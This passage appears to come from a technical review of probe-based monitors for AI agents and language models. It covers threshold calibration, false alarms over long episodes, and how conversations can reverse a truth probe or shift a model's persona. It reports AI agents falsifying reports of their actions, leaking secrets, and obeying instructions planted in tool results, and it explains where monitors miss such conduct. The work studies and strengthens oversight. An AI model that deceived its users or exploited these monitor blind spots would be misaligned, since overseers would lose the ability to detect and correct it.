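The problem did not show up in the AUROC, because the correction did not change any response's score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as which layer to use, could greatly change how much the probe caught at its threshold.

### False alarms over many steps

The calculation for stray tokens in a long prompt also works for an agent's steps. If a clean episode has *n* independent steps, each with a false positive rate of *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is

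*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If each clean step has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold and steps are independent, a clean episode of 100 steps has a 63% chance of raising an alarm. If the steps are fully correlated, so that either every step in an episode exceeds the threshold or none does, the chance is 1%. To keep false alarms to 1% of clean episodes when steps are independent, the developer must set the threshold so that about 0.01% of clean steps exceed it.

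The false-alarm rate per episode can be higher than it would be if steps were independent. Gao points out that, without any assumption about how steps are related, the rate can be anywhere from *p* to *np*, capped at 100%. In the example, 100 clean episodes contain 10,000 steps and about 100 false alarms, so every episode has a false alarm if each one falls in a different episode.

An experiment in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how much correlation between alarms can help. One agent repeatedly asks another for a secret, such as a password-like token, that the second agent's operator has told it to keep private. A probe checks the second agent's activations before each of its outputs. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of the agent's outputs in conversations without such requests raised an alarm. Episodes in which the agent kept the secret had a median of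 23 scored outputs, so if alarms were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one false alarm. The actual figure was 59%, because alarms tended to cluster in the same episodes.

To see the downside of a stricter threshold, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful steps follow bell curves with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. This gives an AUROC of 0.98. The table shows how two thresholds perform before and after a change of context moves every score by half a standard deviation, if steps are independent.

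| Threshold set for | Change in all scores | False positive rate per step | Clean 100-step episodes with an alarm | Harmful steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per step | none | 1% | 63% | 75% |
| 1% per step | up by 0.5 | 3.4% | 97% | 88% |
| 1% per step | down by 0.5 | 0.24% | 21% | 57% |
| 1% per episode | none | 0.01% | 1% | 24% |
| 1% per episode | up by 0.5 | 0.064% | 6% | 41% |
| 1% per episode | down by 0.5 | 0.0012% | 0.1% | 11% |

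The AUROC is 0.98 in every row, but the share of harmful steps caught ranges from 11% to 88%, and the share of clean episodes with at least one alarm ranges from 0.1% to 97%. The upward shift multiplies the false positive rate by more than six at the stricter threshold and by about three at the looser one.

Long tasks can also help a monitor. If an agent's misconduct takes five steps and the strict threshold has an independent 24% chance of catching each one, the chance of at least one correct alarm is about 75%. A single harmful action, such as sending a file to the wrong person, gives the monitor only one chance.

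### Deceptive reports and failing robots

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on agents doing simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. The agents worked under pressure, such as a notice that claimed authority or a tool that returned an error. A language model judged whether each agent's report to the user matched the record of its actions. The most common kind of deception was falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts.

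The researchers replayed the text of each episode through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded its activations at one layer for the text the agent had written. A linear probe scored each token, and the highest score became the episode's score. The probe therefore measured how GLM-4.7-Flash processed the transcript, not the agent's own computation when it produced the false report.

On episodes from Gemini models, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. The team set its thresholds by the false positive rate per neutral turn, where a turn is roughly what this report calls a step. At a 1% rate, the probe caught 7 of the 37 episodes with falsification (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 5% it caught all 37. The highest score in each of 30 episodes therefore lay between the 1% and 5% thresholds, so a small shift in scores could greatly change how many episodes the probe catches.

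These false-alarm rates are per turn, and the benchmark's episodes averaged 16 turns, so the chance of a false alarm during an episode is higher. If turns were independent, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of clean 16-turn episodes, and a 5% rate would produce at least one in about 56%. Zhang, Yan and colleagues did not report the rate per episode. The detection rates are also imprecise because there were only 37 positive cases.

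Tehabsim and colleagues found an even steeper change in the detection rate for a single family of jailbreaks. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on these attacks. It caught 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% per prompt, and all of them at 7.6%.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes a robotics probe that gave many warnings despite a high AUROC. OpenVLA turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and Mahato and Ren trained the probe to recognise the steps shortly before it failed in a simulator. In failed episodes where a black rectangle covered part of the image, the probe ranked these steps above others with an AUROC of 0.972. But with a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with unaltered images, it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per unaltered episode.

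The number of steps can explain these warnings. Mahato and Ren's figures imply about 380 steps per episode, so a 5% rate puts about 19 of them above the threshold. Distribution shift can't be the cause, because they set the threshold on the same episodes in which they counted the warnings. Some warnings may have been correct, since "clean" describes only the images, and the robot failed in 43 of 100 clean episodes without the monitor. The AUROC is probably too high, because the training and test episodes started from the same positions.

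### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common misconduct is. Suppose agents run 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, and one episode in 1,000 contains a single harmful step. With the table's looser threshold and no shift, the monitor catches 75 of the 100 harmful steps but also flags about 63,000 clean episodes, so about one flagged episode in 850 contains a harmful step that the monitor caught. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate per episode, it catches 24 harmful steps and flags about 1,000 clean episodes, so about one alarm in 43 is real.

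Experiments usually contain far more misconduct than ordinary use, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. In Raghav's test, 24% of flagged outputs were real leaks. But the agent leaked the secret in 38 of the 89 episodes where the other agent asked for it. If leaks were rarer and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, a smaller share of its alarms would be real.

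The tolerable false positive rate also depends on what the alarm does. The rate per step determines a reviewer's workload if each alarm sends one action for review, but the rate per episode matters more if an alarm stops the agent. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated the trade-off for a robot monitor that counts the steps since the robot last made progress. The monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but stopping the robot saved time overall only if it interrupted at most 1.01% of successful episodes. With a threshold intended to interrupt 5% of them, it interrupted 7.25%.

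### Setting the threshold per episode

A developer who wants to limit false alarms per episode can take the highest score from each clean episode and set the threshold from those maxima. This accounts for correlation between steps. However, the threshold fits only episodes of similar length, because the highest of 200 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 20.

The main drawback is that the monitor misses more cases. Raghav's probe caught 82% of leaking outputs when the threshold was set per output. It caught only 26% of leaking episodes with a threshold that flagged about 5% of the episodes in which the agent kept the secret. Raghav chose this threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of the test episodes in which the agent kept the secret, so a developer needs separate episodes to set it.

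Gao had similar trouble with agents that might obey instructions planted in a tool's results. Each task had ten attempts and counted as one unit, and the threshold limited how many tasks had a false alarm in any attempt. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. Another probe's threshold was meant to keep false alarms below 10% of tasks, but the actual rate was 18.7%. Gao calculated that so many false alarms had only about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the calibration and test tasks were alike, which suggests that a threshold set for the right unit can still fail when the tasks change.

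A strict limit on false alarms can stop a monitor from raising any alarms. *PrefixGuard* (2026) predicts an agent's failures from the record of its actions. When its thresholds were set to allow false alarms in at most 10% of successful episodes, it raised no alarms in 25 of 48 test runs. The monitor sorted episodes into a few risk levels, and in those runs so many successful episodes reached the highest level that raising an alarm only there would still have exceeded the limit.

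*E-valuator* (2025) offers a more formal version of a limit per episode. It turns the scores so far into a running measure of evidence that the agent will fail, and sets a threshold that this measure should rarely exceed at any point in a successful episode. This limits false alarms however many actions the agent takes. But it doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches any failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit.

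### Waiting for more evidence

A developer can also require several high scores in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. If each step has an independent 1% false positive rate, a given pair of consecutive steps has a 0.01% chance of both exceeding the threshold. Requiring two high scores in a row therefore reduces the chance of a false alarm in a clean 100-step episode from 63% to about 1%. However, it delays the alarm by at least one step, and the monitor misses any harmful action that raises the score only once. If the monitor has an independent 75% chance of catching each of two harmful steps, it catches both only 56% of the time.

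Requiring two consecutive high scores helps less when high scores come in clusters. If the rate is still 1% per step, but each high score has a 50% chance of being followed by another, about 39% of clean 100-step episodes have at least one high score and 22% have two in a row. Mahato and Ren already required two consecutive high scores before a warning, and they observed 3.32 warnings per episode. With 380 independent steps and a 5% rate, there would have been fewer than one.

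*CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate a computer, instead keeps a running total of scores. At each step it adds the new score and subtracts a fixed amount, but the total can't fall below zero. A few low-scoring steps can cancel an isolated high score, while a series of moderately high scores can still trigger an alarm. At its strictest setting, the monitor raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful episodes and caught 28% of failures. At its loosest, the rates were 15.9% and 61%.

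The median alarm came 42 steps before the end of the episode at the strictest setting and 19 steps before the end at the loosest. In any given episode, a higher threshold can only delay the alarm, so the strictest setting must have caught a different mix of failures, probably ones in which the agent continued for a long time after going wrong.

Another option is to raise an alarm only when a second monitor agrees, but this misses any case the second monitor misses. Raghav paired the probe with monitors that read the text of the same input, and kept the limit on false alarms per episode. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10.

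### Recalibrating on long harmless tasks

When the scores have shifted, the most direct remedy is to reset the threshold using harmless tasks like those the monitor will handle. This requires no examples of misconduct. But if some of those tasks contain undetected misconduct, their high scores can raise the threshold and make the monitor miss similar cases later.

A monitor may turn out to be less useful than it seemed once its threshold is recalibrated. When Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds on prompts from real users, the linear probe's false positive rate returned to between 2.8% and 5%, but its average detection rate across attack types fell from 95% to 71% on one language model and from 77% to 40% on another. The earlier detection rates had depended partly on a threshold that caused too many false alarms.

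One new threshold may not suit every stage of a task. In successful robot runs, for example, normal scores can differ between moving the arm freely and gripping an object, so *ReAP* (2026) uses such runs to set a separate threshold for each point in an episode. An agent that reads files in its first steps and changes them in its last might need something similar, but the developer would need enough clean episodes for every stage. The contrast score that Hollinsworth and colleagues use reduces the need for such adjustments. It subtracts the probe's score after one prewritten answer from its score after the opposite answer, which removes any bias that the context adds to both.

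None of these adjustments can fix a probe that no longer reliably scores harmful prompts above harmless ones. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes for harmful requests had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad test set. On 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, their AUROCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At the original thresholds, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless prompts. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlapped.

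## How the meaning of an internal direction can change during a conversation

A conversation can reverse a probe's ranking, so that false statements score above true ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues observed this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). At the start of a conversation, one direction in the activations gave true answers higher scores than false ones. By the end, the direction still separated true from false answers strongly on the topics the conversation had covered, but the false answers scored higher.

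### Measuring whether true answers still score higher

The team used two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space or whether the model is a large language model, should have the same answer in any context. The other questions were about the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer, and the team checked the results by hand. "Yes" was therefore correct as often as "no", so a probe that only detected the word "yes" would do no better than chance.

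The team ran each question through Gemma twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them score both answers, including the one Gemma would not have chosen. They trained a probe, a logistic regression, on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and kept 10% for testing. They chose the layer by checking the probe on held-out generic questions, both without any earlier text and after the conversations they wanted to study. This choice favoured the probe, since a developer who had never seen those conversations could not have tuned it this way.

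The results are summarised by a margin score:

*margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]*

Here *φ* is the probe's score for an answer *a* to question *qᵢ*, *aᵢ⁺* is the factual answer, *aᵢ⁻* is the other answer, and the sum is over all the questions in a set. The table shows the calculation for two questions with invented scores.

| Question | Factual answer | Scores before (factual, false) | Difference | Scores after (factual, false) | Difference |
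|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through the vacuum of space? | No | 3, −2 | 5 | −1, 2 | −3 |
| Are you a large language model? | Yes | 2, −1 | 3 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| Margin | | | 8 | | −4 |

If the context had lowered every score by 4, the margin would still be 8, because the shift cancels in each subtraction. A negative margin therefore means the order of the answers has reversed, at least for the questions with the largest differences. Hollinsworth and colleagues' contrast score cancels such shifts in the same way, but it would not correct a reversal.

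### Opposite day

The first test used a script of three short exchanges. In the first, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for opposite answers, and the model agrees by replying that it is not opposite day. In the other two, the model answers questions falsely, saying for example that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the announcement, the probe separated true from false answers to held-out questions much less clearly. After the two false answers, the margin was negative, meaning that false answers scored higher than true ones. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

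Gemma's own answers had changed too, and its accuracy on general facts had fallen from 99.0% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suspected that their direction tracked the answer the model was expected to give. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so in ordinary prompts the expected answer is also the true one, and a regression can't separate the two.

To separate factual truth from the expected answer, the team added an opposite-day version of each generic training question and labelled the answers by whether they were factually true. "No" was labelled as the factual answer to the question about sound in space, with or without the opposite-day script. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would misclassify the opposite-day examples, so the regression had to fit a direction that tracked something else. The team used this retrained direction in the main experiments.

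### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

One conversation, taken from earlier research, was about whether the chatbot in it was conscious. The other was a role-play in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions) and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the team replayed both through Gemma as though the replies were its own and tested the questions at several points.

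In both conversations, the retrained direction reversed on questions about the topic, where the margin became negative. The margin for generic questions stayed positive and changed little. The accuracy table shows a similar pattern in Gemma's answers.

| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
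| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

A monitor that relied on this direction would have classified Gemma's false claims about chakras as factual and raised no alarm. It might have raised one if Gemma had gone back to saying true things about chakras. Testing the monitor on general facts in the middle of the conversation would not have exposed the fault, because the probe still ranked those correctly.

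The chakras conversation is the better test because the right answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute. In the consciousness conversation, the order of the scores reversed and all the scores also moved towards the non-factual end, so a monitor's original threshold would have been wrong too. The question sets may have been small, since the accuracies are consistent with as few as 22 questions on consciousness and 18 on chakras.

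Retraining on opposite-day examples made little difference here. The retrained direction reversed much as the original had. The added examples evidently made the probe robust to one kind of inversion, but that robustness did not extend to a conversation that led to false answers in a different way.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a truth direction without labels by searching for scores that are consistent between the "yes" and "no" answers to the same question. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After the conversations, these directions were usually at or below chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and many did worse than chance even on generic facts.

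### What made the reversal stronger or weaker

The reversal was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. The team reused the user's messages, changing them only where Gemma's new replies required it. Because the effect depended little on who wrote the conversation, researchers can study it more easily by replaying one script through many models.

Fiction had a much weaker effect than the conversations did. In this test the user asks for a story, the model supplies one, and the questions follow. The margins hardly moved after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name. So strange claims in the context are not enough to reverse the direction.

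Choosing another layer would not have avoided the problem, because the reversal was present from around layers 24 to 26, where the probe first identified factual answers reliably, through the later layers. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but somewhat weaker change, and the 4-billion version showed little. The smallest model may make less use of its context, so the result doesn't establish that size itself is the cause.

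Evidence from model families other than Gemma 3 is limited. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even with no earlier text. The team therefore had no reliable baseline for measuring a change and did not run the longer conversations on it. As a result, the reversals after a full conversation come only from Gemma 3 models.

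### Beliefs, roles and imperfect substitutes for truth

One explanation is that the conversation changes what the model believes. The probe would then still measure the model's beliefs correctly, but it could not be used to check whether claims are true. A lie detector built on the probe would not flag the false claims either, because a model that believes them is not lying.

Lampinen and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the direction tracks what someone in the model's current role would say. This would be worse for a lie detector. If a model played a dishonest salesman, its sales claims could score as true because they are what the salesman would say.

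The probe may instead have measured something that merely correlated with truth in the short training prompts, such as how well an answer fits the preceding text. In that case, a stable representation of truth might exist elsewhere in the activations, and more varied training examples might help a developer find it.

The best evidence against a change of belief comes from a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The probe's scores swung back and forth as Gemma processed each side's messages, and something that changes with every message would hardly count as a belief. The team also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras recovered substantially but did not become positive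 again. The margin on generic facts unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

The weak effect of stories fits the role explanation, because the model narrates a story without claiming anything about itself. But the weak effect doesn't rule out a change of belief, since a story labelled as fiction gives the model no reason to believe what it describes.

Playing a role does not always reverse a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe to score claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" transmits light waves. When given the role in a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every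 time, but the probe scored the character's false beliefs as only slightly more true than other falsehoods.

The probe in this experiment may have held up because Llama's context contained only a description of its character or some biographical questions and answers, whereas Gemma's contained several replies in which it had apparently already made the false claims. The differences in model and topic could also explain the result. Sturgeon and colleagues compared claims that the character would accept with false claims that it would reject, and found that the direction separating the two was almost at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that, at least in Llama, a probe can measure truth without also measuring what the character would accept.

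The same study found a deeper change in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in many unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In Llama, the scores of false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 28% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. When a user questioned its false claims, this model defended 56% of them, while models fine-tuned to play the historical characters defended only 14.2% of their characters' false beliefs. Questioning a model's claims could therefore help distinguish a role from something closer to a belief, although fine-tuning changes a model's weights and a conversation does not.

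Other findings suggest that many truth probes measure truth only imperfectly. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), which tested four models and three probing methods, found that context with no bearing on a statement's truth still changed its score considerably. Putting statements in chat format can also make a probe fail. When Sturgeon and colleagues applied a probe trained on plain statements to statements in chat format, its performance fell to chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, but it still worked at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92.

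A probe can also perform worse than chance when nobody is playing a role. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on single questions to detect when information needed for an answer was missing, then tested the probes on 423 conversations in which the user reveals one requirement of a task per message. The probe should indicate that information is missing until the user has supplied enough. At the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best on single questions, AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of four models. Probes at their best layer classified the information as sufficient too early in 74% to 98% of conversations, usually by one or two turns.

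In these conversations, the direction that separated complete from incomplete requests was between 57 and 81 degrees away from the directions found with single questions (90 degrees would mean no relation). Probes trained on the conversations reached AUROCs of about 0.93, so the activations did contain the information, but a classifier that only counted words in the user's messages did equally well. A simpler possible explanation for the low AUROCs is that scores drifted upwards with each message. Complete requests tend to come later, so they would then score as more incomplete than the earlier ones.

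For Gemma, these results favour the role explanation over a change of belief. They don't clearly distinguish it from the explanation that the direction tracks an imperfect substitute for truth, because what a role would assert is itself a substitute that works well in ordinary prompts. Lampinen and colleagues did not establish the mechanism, and they note that asking the test question might itself change the role. The difference matters to developers mainly because it affects the remedy. If a separate truth direction exists, developers may be able to find it with better training examples. But if the model represents truth only relative to its role, no linear probe for truth will be reliable across roles.

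### The number of turns and what they contain

The margin in these experiments often changed from turn to turn, and Lampinen and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the cause was the conversation's content rather than its length. Three short exchanges were enough to reverse the first direction on opposite day, while the story about the sun, which the team had requested at ten pages, had almost no effect. Generic facts also kept their place at the turn when facts about chakras reversed. The study covers only a few conversations, none as long as an agent's longest transcripts, so it can't rule out an additional effect of length.

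Position alone may have some effect. Many language models encode only the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) explains how absolute position still affects the computation. Each token divides its attention among itself and all earlier tokens, so attention is split among more tokens later in the text. The first token, which has nothing before it, also leaves a fixed trace that later tokens can pick up.

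Adding meaningless text to a prompt can be enough to disrupt a probe. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) added padding to the prompts of Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, while it classified online comments. The padding changed the activations, made probes transfer less well and lowered the model's performance on the task. The study does not show that padding can reverse a truth direction.

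Activations also change as ordinary text accumulates. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that in two language models, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at a given position rose steadily through the text. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. In real text, position and the amount of preceding content increase together, so these measurements don't separate their effects.

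*Shadows in the Attention* (2025) compared the effects of adding relevant and irrelevant context over 15 rounds. Its measures of internal drift rose at first and levelled off after about five to seven rounds. In Llama-3 8B, a measure based on the angle between activations rose from 0.1925 after one round of relevant context to 0.2116 after fifteen. With irrelevant context, it ended at 0.1977. By this measure, most of the drift occurred in the first round, and relevance added a little. A second measure, based on entropy, grew much more, from 0.62 to 1.46 with relevant context, so the amount of drift depends heavily on the measure used.

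The direction that carries a piece of information can rotate gradually during a conversation even if the information remains available. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) studied discussions between models and fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn. Directions from neighbouring turns were the most alike, and they became more alike as the discussion went on, so most of the rotation happened early. The main analysis used one direction fitted to all turns together, which is a sensible precaution for a monitor too.

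By contrast, *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found little cumulative change over 15 turns. It measured how much a trained linear projection improved on the raw activations. Between the first and last turn, this advantage changed by 0.008 in a Qwen model and 0.017 in a Mistral model, within the preset limit of 0.05. A Llama model narrowly exceeded the limit, at 0.053. These figures measure how much a linear method can extract at each turn, so they don't rule out that the direction rotates during the conversation. A projection fitted to each turn can follow that rotation, but a monitor fitted once before deployment cannot.

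### Drift away from the assistant persona

If the role determines what a direction stands for, a developer needs to know when the role changes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of this in *The Assistant Axis*. They instructed three open models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the average over all fully played characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour, which gave a direction they called the Assistant Axis. A high score on this axis means the model is close to its usual helpful assistant persona.

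The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of the three other models played the user.

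The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on accumulated drift. A numerical summary of that message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. Earlier turns can still have an indirect effect because the latest message depends on them.

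A low score on the axis could warn a developer that other probes may have become less reliable, although Lu and colleagues did not test it for this purpose. They did find that when a model had played a character in its first reply, a position further from the assistant was associated with more harmful answers to the next question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harm also depended on the character. A model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel, although the two characters were about equally far from the assistant.

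Coding conversations stayed stable, which is encouraging for monitors of coding agents, but real sessions are much longer than 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding-agent sessions at various points and asked the model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. In one session with 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models sounded less like the usual assistant after the real text than after the filler, by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, they were more likely to name a favourite language instead of saying they had no preferences.

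Across 57 sessions, this drift was present at the first measurement and declined slightly as the sessions got longer. Shuffled text from a real session, or text from an unrelated one, had about the same effect as the original, which suggests that the kind of content mattered more than the history of the task. Answers to simple factual questions did not change in 21 of 22 models, similar to how Gemma's representations of generic facts mostly stayed the same.

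The size of the drift is uncertain because it depended on which language model judged the answers. With five judges combined, the average difference across the sessions shrank to 0.037 points. Ding and colleagues measured what models wrote, which may not correspond closely to the Assistant Axis. When they pushed Qwen3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end of the axis, its answers did not become more assistant-like. The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the same intervention had opposite effects before and after the chakras conversation.

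## Training on short answers, easy questions and instructed lies

A probe's training examples usually differ in more than the property the developer wants to detect. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. It would do just as well on similar examples, and the problem would show only when a model lies without being instructed to.

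Developers train probes on short answers, easy questions and instructed lies because these are simple to produce and label. Testing the probes on long answers, hard questions and lies the model was not told to tell helps show what the probes have learned.

### From short answers to long ones

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect made-up entities, meaning names, dates, citations and other specific items that a model had invented. For the long answers, they asked models to write in detail about subjects such as viral DNA replication, famous people and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, then marked the entities in each answer and looked for evidence that they were correct. Entities without enough support counted as hallucinated. For the short answers, they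 used trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and labelled only the entity that answered the question.

A linear probe scored each token. An entity's score was the highest among its own tokens, so the surrounding text could not dilute it as it would with mean pooling. The researchers compared probes by AUROC, so a misplaced threshold could not affect the comparison. Any difference in performance between two such probes on the same test answers must therefore come from the directions they learned.

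Using Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained some probes only on short answers and others only on long ones, with training sets of different sizes. On long answers, the probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than those trained on long ones at every training set size. More short examples improved them but did not close the gap. On short answers, the probes trained on long ones scored less than 0.05 AUROC lower than those trained on short ones.

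Even applying a probe to another model's writing reduced performance less than going from short to long answers. A stronger type of probe, which also makes small changes to the weights of the model it is attached to, typically had an AUROC on other models' text within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on that model's own text.

### Why the loss is larger in one direction

Obeso and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to differences in the data, not to the simplicity of linear probes, but they did not test which differences matter. One plausible difference is the reason for the model's uncertainty. A model that is unsure of the next word in a trivia answer is usually unsure of the answer itself, but in a long answer it may be unsure only because it could mention several true things next.

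Their results for token entropy, a simpler detector, fit this explanation. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.938 on trivia answers, slightly better than the 0.918 of a linear probe trained on both kinds of answer. On long answers, entropy's AUROC fell to 0.742, while the probe's was 0.854. A probe trained only on trivia can therefore do well by measuring uncertainty, but one trained on long answers needs a more specific signal, which would still work on trivia.

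Whether an answer mixes true and false entities may also matter. A trivia answer contains one labelled entity, so a probe can do well by detecting questions about obscure subjects. A long answer often contains both correct and invented entities, and the obscurity of the question can't distinguish them because they all answer the same question.

Some of the gap may also come from errors in the labels. In a check of 50 entities, a human annotator agreed with Claude's labels 84% of the time. In a second check with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The same procedure labeled the long training answers and the long test answers, so a probe trained on long answers could learn the procedure's systematic mistakes and gain a small advantage in the test.

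Testing a monitor on short answers can make it look better than it will be in use. With Llama-3.3-70B and a false positive rate of 10% per entity, a linear probe trained on both short and long answers caught 86% of the hallucinated trivia answers but only 65% of the hallucinated entities in long answers. Training on mostly long answers and some short ones gave the best overall results. However, the long answers were only several paragraphs each, so the study provides little evidence about transcripts hundreds of times longer.

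Probes can also lose accuracy when only the form of the question changes. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tested probes that estimate a model's uncertainty on open questions, multiple-choice questions and tasks where the model verifies a claim. The probes performed clearly worse on data sets they weren't trained on, especially when the type of task changed. Raw activations worked better than simpler features, such as the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but their advantage narrowed considerably after these changes.

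### From easy questions to hard ones

Easy questions are the natural training data for a truth probe because people can check the model's answers, but the probe would be most useful on questions that people can't check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this situation. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

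The researchers ranked the questions in 12 data sets by difficulty and called the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. In the main test, they trained a probe on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and applied it to hard questions with Bob. A successful probe would indicate the correct answer even though the model had learned to give the wrong one. They measured success as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

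*share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

On hard questions, a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts had an average AUROC of 0.87 (the ceiling), and a probe trained on the wrong labels in Bob's prompts averaged 0.53 (the floor). The best method recovered 75% of the gap between them, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

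Most of what the probes learned from easy questions therefore carried over, but the amount depended heavily on the subject. The best method recovered between 40% (for science questions) and 92% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. This range excludes two data sets in which the floor and ceiling were too close for a useful comparison. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the test on Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, and obtained AUROCs above 0.70.

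In several of these data sets, a hard question requires the same kind of work as an easy one. For example, the difficulty of an addition problem was measured by the size of the smaller number. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) instead increases the number of steps needed to check a statement. The simplest statements name the country a city is in. Harder ones state that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, or give the result of a calculation with up to three operations.

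Poulis and colleagues found that a few such steps were enough to make truth probes carry over much less well. The probes were reliable mainly when the model only had to recall facts, and became unreliable when it had to work out and keep track of intermediate results. The harder statements about cities require the same kind of facts as the easy ones, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. One exception was a counting task in which statements said how many of two cities were in a country. Probes trained on these statements classified them almost perfectly.

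Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can judge the two-city version without counting, by checking each city separately as it would for a statement that joins two facts with "and". In line with this, the truth of two-city statements became detectable at about the same layers as the truth of simple facts, while for five cities and for arithmetic it became detectable only at later layers. A developer who uses easy statements to choose which layer to monitor may therefore pick one where the model hasn't yet worked out whether a harder statement is true.

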